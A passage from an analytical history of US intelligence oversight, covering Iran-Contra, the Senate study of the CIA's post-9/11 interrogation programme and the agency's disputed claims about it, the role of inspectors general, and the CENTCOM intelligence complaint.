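On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the contras and captured an American crewman, Eugene Hasenfus. On 3 November *Ash-Shiraa*, a Lebanese magazine, reported that McFarlane had made a secret trip to Tehran and that the United States was supplying Iran with arms. The source was apparently a rival faction within Iran's leadership, which the administration could not keep quiet as it could its own officials.

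North and Poindexter spent part of November preparing a false history of the arms sales. On 21 November, North and his secretary shredded documents after learning that the attorney general, Edwin Meese, would look into the sales. Poindexter tore up the finding that Reagan had signed the previous December. The next day Meese's staff found a memorandum in North's office that mentioned using $12 million from the sales to help the contras. Meese announced the diversion on 25 November.

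North and Poindexter had also deleted thousands of computer messages. Investigators recovered many of them, including the "Well done" message, from the White House computer system's backup tapes.

The first inquiry was conducted by a three-member board that Reagan appointed under John Tower, a former senator who had been vice chairman of the Church Committee. It reported in February 1987 that Reagan had supervised his staff too loosely, and it found no evidence that he knew about the diversion. But the board could not compel anyone to testify, and North and Poindexter refused to speak to it.

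A joint inquiry by the House and Senate followed in November 1987. It could issue subpoenas, and it obtained testimony from North and Poindexter by promising not to use their words against them in court. The majority found a pattern of secrecy and deception, and said Reagan should have known what his national security advisers were doing even if he did not. The Church Committee had applied the same standard to earlier presidents. A minority of eight Republicans thought the administration had made mistakes of judgment but denied any systematic disregard for the law.

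Lawrence Walsh, an independent prosecutor, finished his report in 1993. Juries convicted North and Poindexter, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because the men's testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at their trials. McFarlane pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned McFarlane and five others, including Weinberger, whose trial had not yet begun.

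Walsh concluded that Reagan had created the conditions in which others committed crimes, but found no credible evidence that Reagan had broken a criminal law. He also found that senior officials had withheld their relevant notes from the earlier inquiries. Weinberger's notes, which he had deposited in the Library of Congress, recorded a meeting in December 1985 at which he warned that the arms sales were illegal. According to the notes, Reagan said he could answer charges of illegality, but not the charge that he had passed up a chance to free the hostages.

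The notes make it hard to argue that Reagan's staff kept him uninformed about Iran. He heard the objections to the arms sales and went ahead. The argument that his staff deceived him applies to the diversion, and possibly to details of the contra operation.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress concluded from the Iran-Contra affair that the CIA was not inclined to police itself adequately. In 1989, Congress gave the agency an inspector general with a legal duty to report to Congress.

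### Who deceived whom, and how people found out

In the table, the time before exposure runs from the start of a programme to the first substantial public account of it.

| Case | Who misled or bypassed whom | How it came out | Approximate time before exposure | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro plots | CIA officers misled the attorney general and McCone | Press reports, then a Senate inquiry | 15 years | Information monopoly, with some chosen ignorance |
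| Chile coup effort | Nixon bypassed the 40 Committee; the CIA withheld papers from the Senate | Senate inquiry and later declassification | 5 years | A president using secrecy against other overseers |
| MKUltra | CIA leaders kept it from everyone outside | Official inquiries, then a records request | 22 years | Information monopoly |
| COINTELPRO | The FBI gave its superiors partial accounts | Burglary and a reporter's lawsuit | 15 years | Information monopoly, with some chosen ignorance |
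| SHAMROCK | The NSA apparently did not tell presidents after Truman | Senate staff and the press | 30 years | Information monopoly, and the value of inspection |
| Iran arms sales | Reagan withheld them from Congress | Foreign magazine | 15 months | A president using secrecy, and an alarm from abroad |
| The diversion | Poindexter and North kept it from Congress and, by Poindexter's account, from Reagan | Attorney general's inquiry | Under a year | Information monopoly in the service of deniability |

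The cases differ in whether the agency acted alone, and MKUltra is the best example of one that did. In Chile and in the arms sales to Iran, the president wanted the operation and wanted it kept from other overseers. Congress faced an information monopoly in these cases too, but the president shared it with the people carrying out the operation, so giving him better information would not have helped Congress.

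Supporters of oversight that relies on alarms can point out that all of these secrets eventually came out, and that the Iran arms sales lasted only fifteen months. Those sales depended on Iranian officials, Israeli suppliers and private middlemen, any of whom could talk, whereas SHAMROCK needed only a few telegraph executives, who had strong reasons to keep quiet. The number of outsiders and their reasons to stay silent may therefore have mattered more than the notification law. But we only know about secrets that someone exposed, so we can't infer from these cases how many comparable programmes stayed hidden.

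How much investigators could reconstruct depended heavily on who else held records. The people running MKUltra destroyed their own files but forgot the invoices in the budget section's boxes. North shredded his papers, but other people controlled the computer backups and Weinberger's notes. In the Chile case, the CIA had written most of the records of its dealings with the White House, and the committee could not see the White House calendars, so investigators had to choose between Kissinger's recollection and Karamessines's.

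## What the CIA told its overseers about detention and interrogation

Investigators of the Cold War programmes had to rely on surviving papers and whatever the agencies handed over. Between 2009 and 2012, staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence read more than six million pages of CIA records about the agency's secret detention and interrogation of suspected terrorists after the 9/11 attacks. They could compare what CIA officials had told each overseer with what CIA officers had told one another. The resulting *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is therefore probably the best-documented test of whether overseers can learn what a secret agency is doing.

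### The programme

On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat to Americans. The authorisation did not mention interrogation. The CIA first concluded that US military bases would be the best places to hold prisoners. But in March 2002, when it was about to take custody of its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, it chose a secret site abroad. One reason was that it would have had to declare a prisoner on a military base to the Red Cross.

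Two psychologists working under contract, neither of whom had ever been an interrogator, drew up the interrogation methods. They had worked at an Air Force school that prepares American personnel for harsh treatment in captivity, and they adapted its exercises. The CIA called these methods "enhanced interrogation techniques". They included slamming detainees against a wall, shutting them in a box, keeping them awake for days, and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a detainee's face so that he cannot breathe. The Justice Department approved the techniques on 1 August 2002, and that month interrogators used the waterboard on Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times.

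The Senate committee counted at least 119 detainees. At least 39 underwent the techniques, and at least 26 did not meet Bush's standard for detention. One man died in November 2002, probably of hypothermia, after CIA officers left him half-naked and chained to a concrete floor. The agency last used the techniques in November 2007, and President Barack Obama banned them in January 2009.

### From destroyed tapes to six million pages

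In 2005 the CIA destroyed videotapes of its interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another detainee, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Mark Udall, a Democratic member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in a speech, *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), that the agency did this over the objections of Bush White House officials. The committee began its inquiry in December 2007 by looking into the destruction of the tapes. Its staff spent part of 2008 reading thousands of cables that officers in the field had sent about the two men's interrogations. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole programme.

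The CIA's cables are not a full substitute for the destroyed interrogation tapes. During one waterboarding session, Abu Zubaydah became "completely unresponsive", with bubbles rising through his open mouth. CIA medical staff and lawyers mentioned this in emails, but no cable described it. The CIA's inspector general, who had reviewed the tapes before they were destroyed, did not note the incident either. A catalogue of the tapes showed that recordings of a 21-hour period, including two waterboarding sessions, were already missing.

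The destruction of the tapes also led the Justice Department to open a criminal investigation, which the attorney general, Eric Holder, widened in August 2009 to cover the interrogations. CIA employees might have incriminated themselves by talking, so the agency would not compel them to appear before the committee. As a result, the committee interviewed no CIA officials. It used earlier testimony and transcripts of interviews that the inspector general and the CIA's oral history programme had already conducted.

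The CIA insisted that committee staff read the records in a building it leased instead of at the Senate. According to Udall, the agency paid contractors to read every page several times before releasing it. He said that the agency twice removed documents from the committee's database in 2010, nearly 1,000 in all, and that it claimed the White House had told it to. The White House held back another 9,400 documents without formally claiming executive privilege.

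The committee approved the study, which ran to more than 6,700 pages, by 9 votes to 6 in December 2012. In December 2014, after long arguments with the administration over what to black out, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages and a list of 20 findings. The full study stayed classified.

### What each overseer heard

| Overseer | First CIA briefing on the specific techniques | What had already happened |
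|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the Senate committee | September 2002 | The Justice Department had approved the techniques and interrogators had used them |
| Secretaries of state and defense | September 2003 | The CIA had been holding detainees for about 18 months |
| President Bush, according to CIA records | April 2006 | 38 of the 39 detainees concerned had undergone the techniques |
| Other members of the Senate committee | 6 September 2006 | 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered custody |

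The Justice Department heard about the techniques first, because the CIA wanted its approval. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which tells agencies what the law allows, relied on the CIA for the facts about how detainees lived, how interrogators used the techniques, what physical effects the techniques had and whether they worked. The office did not check this information independently, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found important inaccuracies in it. The lawyers had warned that their conclusions might not apply if the facts changed, but the CIA rarely told them when it discovered that it had given them wrong information.

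The Justice Department first approved the techniques in August 2002, relying on inaccurate CIA claims about Abu Zubaydah's position in al-Qaida and on the interrogators' certainty that he was withholding information about planned attacks. Its opinions in 2005 and 2007 found the techniques lawful partly on the grounds that they produced intelligence the government could not get otherwise. Exaggerating the programme's success could therefore strengthen the legal case for it as well as improve the agency's reputation.

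The president's knowledge is harder to establish. CIA records contain no sign that anyone briefed Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006, and two successive directors, George Tenet and Porter Goss, told the inspector general they had not briefed him. But Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had discussed the techniques with Tenet in 2002 and personally approved them. John Rizzo, the CIA lawyer, disputes this in his own memoir. In the Cold War cases, by contrast, presidents or their defenders said the presidents had not known.

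The White House also directed that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, and Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, should not hear the details until September 2003. That July, Rizzo wrote in an email that the White House was extremely concerned that Powell "would blow his stack" if anyone briefed him. The CIA told American ambassadors in countries with secret prisons not to discuss the prisons with the State Department, and it refused requests from the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, for access to detainees.

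White House officials who knew about the programme received inaccurate accounts of it, and CIA officials did not always answer their specific questions truthfully or fully. In July 2003 CIA briefers warned them that ending the programme would cause loss of life, "possibly extensive".

Until September 2006, the CIA briefed only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate committee. When Bob Graham, then the chairman, asked for more information in 2002, the agency did not respond, and its staff noted in internal messages that he would be leaving the committee in January. Turnover on the committee, which Zegart blamed for members' inexperience, thus also let the agency avoid a question by waiting for the member who asked it to leave. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV later tried to investigate as vice chairman, and in 2006 the CIA refused to provide documents that the full committee had requested.

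The other members got their first briefing on the day Bush announced the programme to the public. That briefing and later ones contained many errors. Michael Hayden, who became director in 2006, told foreign ambassadors that every member was "fully briefed" and called the effort "America's program", although several senators had written to him criticising the programme. An appendix on his testimony contains more than 30 pages of false statements, according to the National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* (2014).

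About a year after the briefings began, negotiators from both houses added to an intelligence bill a provision that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual. Congress passed the bill in February 2008 and Bush vetoed it. This is some evidence that control of information had affected policy, because Congress voted against the techniques once ordinary members knew about them. But a better-informed Congress still couldn't stop a president who supported the programme.

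The agency also tried to influence what overseers read in the newspapers. In 2005 the deputy head of its counterterrorism centre told a colleague that "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered", warning that Congress would read hostile coverage and cut the agency's powers and budget. The CIA's press office arranged for officials to give selected journalists classified information about the programme, much of it inaccurate, before the full committee had heard anything. Press reports are less useful for alerting overseers to problems when the agency is the anonymous source.

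Some CIA officers objected from the start. One interrogator predicted a "train wreak" [sic] and said he intended to get off before it happened. The National Security Archive reports that when officers at one site protested, Jose Rodriguez, the head of counterterrorism, warned them not to use "speculative language" in cables about whether their activities were legal. At other times supervisors told officers not to put concerns in writing at all, and the committee could find only written objections.

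### One success story, from cable to speech

The CIA defended the techniques mainly by listing terrorist plots that it said the techniques had helped stop. The committee examined 20 of the most frequent and prominent examples and judged all of them wrong in fundamental respects. One example concerned a plot to attack the American consulate and other Western targets in Karachi, Pakistan. The CIA made inaccurate claims about this plot in 17 of 20 documents that it gave policymakers and the Justice Department between July 2003 and March 2009.

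According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the CIA had known about plotting in Karachi since September 2002. That month Pakistani authorities raided an al-Qaida house there and found a letter from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the 9/11 attacks, approving an attack on hotels. The American consulate tightened its security that December.

In April 2003 the Pakistanis learned from an unrelated criminal lead that a pickup truck would be carrying explosives through the city. They stopped it on 29 April, and the driver's information led them to two al-Qaida operatives, Ammar al-Baluchi and Khallad bin Attash. Al-Baluchi told the arresting officer that he had been planning to attack the consulate. He then told another officer, who had gained his trust, that a motorcycle bomb would break the consulate's outer wall and a vehicle full of explosives would go through the gap. CIA officers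 watched some of this questioning by video and reported it in a cable on 2 May.

The CIA took custody of both men later that month and immediately used the techniques on them. The next day it circulated two intelligence reports describing the plot. Within 24 hours, its officers in Karachi replied that they already knew most of this from earlier intelligence or from interviews with the men before their transfer. Several months earlier, Americans had moved out of the housing area named as a target in the reports.

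Mohammed, whom the CIA had been holding since March, had said nothing about these plans while interrogators were using the techniques on him. He discussed them only when interrogators showed him photographs of the two captured men, more than a month after the techniques had ended. The CIA unit pursuing al-Qaida complained in a cable that Americans might have died because of his silence if the Pakistanis had not followed up "unrelated criminal leads". So in May 2003, CIA officers were crediting the Pakistani authorities with stopping the attack.

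By 2005 the CIA was crediting its interrogations with producing intelligence on the Karachi plot. An agency memorandum on the techniques' effectiveness listed the plot first among key intelligence collected "after applying interrogation techniques". The two circulated reports did come after the techniques were used, but al-Baluchi had already given much the same information without them. A briefing prepared for Vice President Dick Cheney in March 2005 described the plot as disrupted and named the three detainees as sources. It included the fact that Mohammed had talked after seeing photographs of the other two in captivity, but left out who had captured them.

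That June, a CIA assessment listed the thwarting of attacks in Karachi as one of the benefits of detaining more terrorists. A footnote to another of its statements about the plot cited one of the May 2003 reports. Anyone who checked the footnote would have found a genuine intelligence report, but probably not the separate cable in which the officers in Karachi had responded to it.

On 6 September 2006 President Bush told the public that terrorists in CIA custody had "helped stop a planned attack on the U.S. consulate in Karachi". CIA staff had checked the speech beforehand. In July 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel quoted the speech's broader claim that the programme had saved innocent lives, and used it to support a finding that the techniques were lawful. The speech was based on information the CIA had supplied, so it was not independent evidence for the agency's claims, although the lawyers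 may have thought it was.

In November 2007 the CIA wrote talking points for its director to use in a meeting with President Bush about waterboarding. In them, the agency listed the Karachi plot among the intelligence obtained from "applying the waterboard along with other interrogation techniques", and claimed that al-Baluchi and bin Attash had revealed it in their first interrogations. No CIA records indicate that interrogators waterboarded either man.

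Someone writing a briefing in 2005 could have copied the claim from an earlier document without knowing it was wrong. The committee's account of the case does not show whether the briefing writers had read the Karachi officers' cable. But innocent error is a much weaker explanation because the committee found several other occasions on which CIA officers pointed out inaccuracies in what the agency was telling overseers, and the agency left them uncorrected.

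### The CIA's reply

In June 2013, John Brennan, who had become the CIA's director that year, sent the committee the agency's reply to its study. Analysts and managers who had made no decisions about the programme had reviewed the study's conclusions and its 20 examples. The CIA (2013) agreed that it had been unprepared to hold prisoners, had detained some people on flawed legal grounds and had rarely looked beyond junior staff when assigning blame. It also admitted that it had let contractors evaluate techniques they had designed, had never properly studied whether the techniques worked and had used the waterboard more often than it had told the Justice Department.

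The agency denied deliberately misleading anyone. It said its statements about 11 of the 20 examples were consistently accurate. It found imprecise language or errors in four more, which it said did not change the main point, and a single imprecise statement in each of another four. It admitted mischaracterising only one case, the Karachi plot, and acknowledged that the error had appeared in Bush's speech.

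The CIA still kept part of its claim, arguing that it should have said that detainees revealed plotting which led the consulate to take further steps to protect its staff. The committee answered that the consulate had taken such steps the previous December and that officers in Karachi had said so at the time.

The CIA argued that the deception implied by the committee's findings would have required a years-long conspiracy involving three directors and a large number of analysts and other officers. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone at the top planned the whole thing. But false claims can spread without a conspiracy if the people who run a programme also report on its results and everyone else repeats what they say. The CIA seems to have recognised this danger, because it recommended that people outside a programme assess how well it works.

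The CIA and the committee were also partly answering different questions. The CIA mostly defended the value of intelligence from detainees, whatever had made them talk. It emphasised how little it had known about al-Qaida in 2001, and complained that the committee had examined claims the CIA made only once while leaving out others it had made seven times in the same documents. The committee was testing the narrower claim the CIA had used to win legal approval, that the techniques themselves had produced otherwise unavailable information.

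In its reply, the CIA wrote that its officers had sincerely believed they could not have got the information any other way, but conceded that such assertions were "inherently speculative". It took no position on whether gentler questioning would have worked, and said nobody could ever know. If so, the agency had no sound basis for telling the Justice Department as a fact that there was no other way to get the information.

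The committee could test whether information was already available by comparing the dates on documents, but the results were still open to dispute. The CIA claimed that interrogating Abu Zubaydah had exposed a plan by Jose Padilla, an American, to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb". Abu Zubaydah had described the plan to FBI agents in April 2002, more than three months before the techniques were approved. The agents were using friendly methods, but the CIA had already kept him naked and short of sleep. The committee did not count this as use of the techniques, because the CIA later applied both measures more harshly, but a critic could reasonably say that the coercion had already begun.

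The rest of the CIA's account was even weaker. Abu Zubaydah did not know Padilla's real name, which the CIA learned from the Pakistani government. CIA specialists traced the bomb idea to a satirical article on how to make an H-bomb. The agency acknowledged concluding early on that the plot could never have worked, but said it had taken until 2007 to consistently stop citing it. The committee found that the agency cited the plot to Congress in October 2007 and publicly stood by its account in 2009.

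An agency can also hold information without recognizing why it matters. The CIA had intelligence about Osama bin Laden's courier before its detainees discussed him, but says it could not distinguish him from many other associates until they did. Brookings' *Senate interrogation report distorts the CIA's success at foiling terrorist plots*, written from the agency's side, makes a similar argument about a plan to fly aircraft into targets on the American West Coast. A foreign source had mentioned the plan, but the article credits detainees with the details needed to stop it. This is a fair objection to treating any earlier mention as proof that the CIA already knew enough, but it doesn't show that the techniques made the detainees talk.

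The CIA also rejected the charge that it had hidden the programme from Congress. It argued that the White House had decided who could know and had restricted briefings to the two leaders of each intelligence committee, though the CIA acknowledged that it had been "comfortable" with this. The restriction explains why most members heard nothing, but not why Graham, who was entitled to a briefing, got no answer to his questions.

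### The minority's objections

Six Republican members of the committee rejected the study. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) thought that the lack of interviews had led to serious errors. They argued that the committee could have questioned CIA officers after Holder closed his investigation on 30 August 2012, more than three months before the committee voted. The committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, replied in her foreword that when the investigation closed, the staff had already finished their research and most of the study.

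The minority had a point about the lack of interviews. Documents can show that a statement was false and that a correction existed, but interviews might have revealed whether the official who made the statement knew about the correction. After ten years of public argument, officials would have had strong reasons to deny knowing, but investigators could have compared their answers with the cables.

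A quotation can mislead when its author isn't there to explain it, and the CIA's reply gives an example. The committee quoted a 2001 draft by CIA lawyers on "a novel application of the necessity defense", the argument that an official broke the law to prevent greater harm. In the committee's account, the lawyers seem to be planning a defence for torture. The CIA pointed out that lawyers use "novel" to mean untested, and that the lawyers had warned in the draft that no American court had accepted the argument in such a case. But they also wrote that the CIA "could argue" it, and in August 2002 the Justice Department included the defence in its legal advice.

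Chambliss and colleagues also objected that the committee had not let the intelligence agencies check the draft for errors before the vote, and had at first requested the emails of only 64 people. They found places where the text went beyond its source. For example, the committee had written that the inspector general "uncovered" unauthorised techniques, when he had only heard allegations he could not confirm. The committee later changed the wording in its summary.

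As evidence of bias, they noted that the summary mentioned Hayden more than 200 times and Tenet only 62 times, although Tenet had run the CIA when it used the harshest techniques. Hayden was the only director who briefed all the members of the oversight committees, so he left far more testimony for the committee to check, which may partly explain the difference.

The minority's most substantial factual challenge concerned the plot against hotels in Karachi. They argued that Abu Zubaydah, after harsh interrogation in April and August 2002, gave information that helped lead to the September raids. Those raids captured Ramzi bin al-Shibh, a senior al-Qaida member, and, in the minority's view, stopped the plot. The committee had found no sign in CIA records that Abu Zubaydah said where bin al-Shibh was. The minority cited four occasions when Abu Zubaydah identified bin al-Shibh in photographs,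 and statements that placed bin al-Shibh in Afghanistan in late 2001. They said interrogators could conclude from this evidence that bin al-Shibh had later joined Mohammed in Karachi.

If the minority are right, interrogation may have helped stop an earlier plot in the same city. The committee treated the two plots as connected because they shared some targets, people and explosives, while the CIA treated them as separate. Either way, the minority's argument doesn't support what Bush said about the consulate, because Pakistani authorities made the April 2003 arrests without any help from CIA detainees.

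### The Panetta Review and the search of the committee's computers

In 2009 Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, set up an internal group to review the documents the agency was giving the committee. The group's drafts became known as the Panetta Review. The CIA did not intend the committee to see them, but unknowingly included some among the six million pages.

Udall described the review to the Senate the day after the committee published its summary. He said the review had found dozens of documents in which the CIA used inaccurate information to justify the techniques. It had also concluded that the agency repeatedly gave Congress, the president and the public false information about how well the techniques worked. If Udall's account is right, the CIA's own staff had reached one of the committee's main conclusions from the same records. That would weaken the agency's argument that the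 Senate staff misread the records because they did not understand intelligence work.

Brennan described the papers as summaries and incomplete drafts, and refused to give the committee a full copy. Without one, outsiders had to choose between his description and Udall's. But Udall received some support in 2013 from Stephen Preston, the CIA's general counsel, who told him in written answers that the agency had given the committee inaccurate information about the programme.

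Committee staff thought the CIA's formal reply contradicted its own review. They took a printed portion of the review from the leased building to their Senate offices because they feared the agency might destroy it, as it had destroyed the tapes. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the computers the committee used in the building, although the agency had agreed to leave those computers alone. The CIA then asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the committee's staff.

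Brennan publicly dismissed the accusation that the CIA had hacked the committee's computers. According to Udall, the CIA's inspector general later found that employees had improperly accessed them, had shown a "lack of candor" when questioned, and had no basis for the criminal complaint. Udall was by then calling for Brennan's resignation. Chambliss and colleagues refer more neutrally to alleged misconduct by both the majority's staff and CIA employees. In March 2014 the committee voted unanimously to ask Brennan about the search, but by December he still had not said who had approved it.

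The committee had obtained unusual access to CIA documents, but it had to read them on computers and premises that the CIA controlled. The agency could therefore withdraw documents after handing them over and find out what the committee had read.

### What the records could settle

The records showed most clearly who had known something and when. In the Karachi case, they were clear enough that the CIA abandoned a claim it had made for six years and a president had repeated. They were much less useful for showing what officials believed, so the evidence that the CIA withheld information on purpose is stronger than the evidence that it lied on purpose. It chose not to answer Graham and refused to give documents to the full committee, but an official who repeated a false success story may have believed it.

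Some overseers were less helpless than others. The Office of Legal Counsel could have asked to see cables before it accepted the CIA's list of successes, and White House officials preferred that Powell not know. Their behaviour fits the view that some overseers avoid information. It doesn't fit Graham and Rockefeller well, because both asked for more information than the CIA would give them.

The full records also arrived too late to affect the main decisions. In May 2003, officers in Karachi had corrected the story about the consulate, but the committee did not begin its full study until almost six years later, and the public did not read the correction until 2014. Obama had banned the techniques two months before the study began. The minority doubted that the study was of much use to policymakers, citing this delay and the lack of recommendations.

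Some of what happened will probably never be known, because nobody wrote it down. More than half of the known detainees passed through a prison the committee called COBALT, where untrained officers often interrogated people without permission or supervision. In 2002, officers there kept almost no detailed records of the interrogations. Senior CIA officials told the inspector general in 2003 that they had known little or nothing about what happened there. At the agency's other prisons, interrogation records became less detailed as the programme went on.

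## Whether inspectors general can get the facts in time

Senate staff began their study of the CIA's interrogation programme almost seven years after the first interrogations. An inspector general already works inside the agency, so this official should have the best chance of getting information the agency controls while a programme is still running.

### How the office works

The CIA has had an inspector general since 1952. For almost forty years the director chose the inspector, received the reports and decided what to do about them, which is why Congress did not hear about the 1963 inspection of MKUltra. The Rockefeller Commission and the Church and Pike committees all recommended strengthening the office. They complained that it had few staff, that the agency ignored it and that officials denied it information. Congress did not enact their recommendations.

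The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed inspectors general in twelve departments and agencies, but not in the CIA. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. They have a right to their agency's records, and they report twice a year to both the agency's head and Congress. The head can add comments to a report but can't rewrite it.

The Iran-Contra affair revived the idea of an independent inspector for the CIA, partly because congressional investigators criticised the existing inspector's inquiry into it. Senator David Boren, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, worked with the White House on a bill that President George H. W. Bush would not veto. It became law in 1989, and the first inspector appointed under it took office in November 1990.

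The law lets the CIA's inspector general question any employee or contractor and read any record an inquiry requires. An inspector general who has tried every alternative and still can't get important documents must tell the congressional intelligence committees immediately. But the director may stop an audit or investigation to protect vital national security interests, and must then give the committees the reasons within seven days. Only the president can remove the inspector general, and must tell the committees why 30 days in advance.

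In 2010 Congress created a similar post, with similar limits, for the intelligence agencies as a group. This inspector general of the intelligence community works in the office of the director of national intelligence.

### The 2004 review of the interrogation programme

The CIA did not tell its inspector general, John Helgerson, about the interrogation programme until after a detainee had died. By then it had held at least 22 people at two sites, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

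*Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), the report by CIA Inspector General Helgerson usually called the Special Review, describes how his office learned of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. The CIA's head of operations told the office about it in November 2002. In January 2003 he passed on allegations that staff had used unauthorised techniques on Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked the office to investigate. The office separately learned that some employees feared human rights violations at an overseas site.

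The head of operations was one of the two officials responsible for running the programme, so its managers did not hide everything from the inspector. But for about eight months after the CIA captured its first detainee, the inspector's right to records was of little use because he did not know they existed.

Once the CIA's inspector general learned of the agency's secret prisons, he had better access than any other overseer. His team of twelve worked for more than a year, visiting the prisons, interviewing over 100 people and reviewing more than 38,000 documents. The Senate committee later reviewed far more documents but interviewed no CIA officials.

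The CIA's interrogation videotapes show the difference an inspector general can make. In late 2002 a lawyer from the agency's general counsel's office watched them to check that interrogators were following the Justice Department's legal opinion. He reported no deviation from the opinion or from the written record. The inspector general's staff reviewed the same 92 tapes in May 2003 and found that 11 were blank, two more were almost blank and two were broken.

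The CIA Inspector General's office also found that interrogators were not using the waterboard as the Justice Department had approved. The legal opinion described a damp cloth and a small, controlled amount of water, but on the tapes the interrogator continuously poured large volumes. According to the Inspector General, one interrogator explained that the CIA's method differed from the version used in military training because it was "for real" and "more poignant and convincing".

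The lawyer and the inspector worked for the same agency and had the same evidence, but the lawyer's office had led the effort to get the interrogation techniques approved, while the inspector's office had no stake in them. The lawyer may have been careless rather than dishonest. The CIA destroyed the interrogation tapes in 2005, so the inspector's description is now one of the few independent accounts of what they showed.

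The review also covered mock executions and threats with a handgun and a power drill. It criticised the CIA's early guidance as inadequate and said the formal rules of January 2003 were an improvement but still left "substantial room for misinterpretation".

### What the inspector got wrong

Helgerson, the CIA Inspector General, and his team were less successful at checking whether the detention and interrogation programme worked. They credited it with helping to identify and capture other terrorists and with warning of plots, but concluded that it was harder to measure whether particular techniques had produced information the agency could not otherwise have obtained.

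The Senate committee found that CIA staff had given the inspector general inaccurate information about how the programme operated and how effective the techniques were, and that his final review included this information. In its 2013 reply, the CIA admitted part of this, saying its own mistakes had caused the review to misdescribe how information from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed contributed to the detention of two terrorists. It called these errors isolated. The committee noted in 2014 that nobody had corrected the review.

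The inspector could check how interrogators used the waterboard by comparing a tape with a legal opinion. Checking whether an interrogation had led to an arrest would have required tracing each piece of intelligence through reports from several countries and finding out who had known it first. The Senate staff later did this for 20 examples, as part of a study that took years. The inspector had less time and relied more on what the programme's staff told him.

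An error of this kind can do more harm in an inspector's report than in an agency's briefing. A senator who had heard the CIA's claims and then read them again in the review could reasonably have thought that someone independent had confirmed them.

Overseers who wanted to check the review had trouble getting the evidence behind it. In additional views published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Senator John D. Rockefeller IV wrote that in 2005 he sought more than 100 documents cited in the report, and that the CIA refused to cooperate. Brent Scowcroft, who chaired the president's outside advisory board on intelligence, also asked for source documents. Helgerson enclosed 34 pages with his reply, *Letter re Report of Special Review*, but told Scowcroft to request the CIA lawyers' papers directly from them.

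The review came out in May 2004, fourteen months after the CIA last used the waterboard. The other techniques continued until 2007, so the review could still affect their use, but the agency decided how to respond. Helgerson's office recommended studying whether the techniques were effective. The CIA commissioned internal and external reviews, but these relied heavily on the opinions of the people running the programme.

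The CIA had an earlier warning in 1984, when its inspector general's office investigated two officers over interrogations and a person's death. Headquarters then sent staff to explain its policy to officers abroad. By 2002 the CIA had no trained interrogators and little institutional memory of the episode. In 2005 Helgerson, the inspector general, told the CIA's director that the agency kept getting into trouble over interrogation because "we do not document and learn from our experience", a remark a senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2014).

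### Pressure on the inspector's office

In 2005 the CIA's director, Porter Goss, asked Helgerson in writing not to begin further reviews of the programme until he had finished the ones under way. Goss could have used his legal power to block an investigation, but he would then have had to explain his reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days, which an informal request did not require.

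His successor, Michael Hayden, went further in 2007 and ordered a review of the inspector's office, led by Robert Deitz, his senior counsel. The Senate committee called this unprecedented and said it was a response to the inspector's inquiries into the interrogation programme.

The CIA acknowledged tension but denied that it had stopped Inspector General Helgerson from doing his job. It said some employees worried about his office's objectivity and about the effect of so many investigations on their work. It counted two major reviews and at least 29 separate investigations of alleged misconduct, some of which the programme's own managers had requested. It also said Helgerson accepted changes to his office's practices in 2008.

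These figures are good evidence that the office kept working, but they don't show whether Helgerson would have opened more inquiries, or pressed harder, if his director had not been investigating him. Employees may have had fair complaints about how they were treated. But an agency's head is a poor choice to judge those complaints when the inspector is examining a programme that the head is defending.

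Inspectors can find misconduct, but they don't decide the punishment. Between 2003 and 2012 the CIA held six proceedings on its officers' conduct in the programme, considering 30 people and sanctioning 16. After the detainee Gul Rahman died in November 2002, an internal board recommended punishing the most junior officer involved, but managers overruled it. The agency later said it had been wrong to hold nobody formally accountable. In the earlier audit example, such leniency weakens deterrence as much as hiding evidence does.

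David Buckley, then the CIA's inspector general, confirmed that agency employees had improperly gained access to the Senate committee's computers. Ballotpedia's *CIA interrogation tactics investigation* describes them as two lawyers and three computer experts. A board appointed by the CIA's director, John Brennan, then recommended no discipline. Buckley's finding still mattered because it contradicted Brennan's public denial and came from inside the agency.

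### The dispute over Islamic State intelligence

In the CIA case, the inspector began with too little information. A dispute at US Central Command, the military headquarters that ran the American campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, shows what can happen when insiders bring evidence to an inspector.

In July 2015 fifty of the command's intelligence analysts signed a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general, alleging that their superiors were rewriting reports to make the war look more successful and holding back less favourable ones. Some of the analysts soon took the story to journalists.

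A congressional report in August 2016 largely supported them. It found "widespread dissatisfaction" among the analysts, and said that reports approved by senior leaders were typically more positive than the facts justified and consistently more positive than other agencies' analysis. For example, an official from the command said publicly that an assault to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul could begin as early as April or May 2015, but it began in October 2016.

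The Pentagon's inspector general finished his investigation of U.S. Central Command in February 2017. He found the allegations that senior leaders had intentionally altered, delayed or suppressed intelligence "largely unsubstantiated", but recommended improvements at the command.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Congress could show that the reports were too optimistic by comparing them with events and with other agencies' work, while the inspector was examining whether the command's leaders had distorted the reports on purpose. A general who sincerely believes the campaign is going well may reject a pessimistic draft, and the final report will look the same as one that was deliberately distorted.

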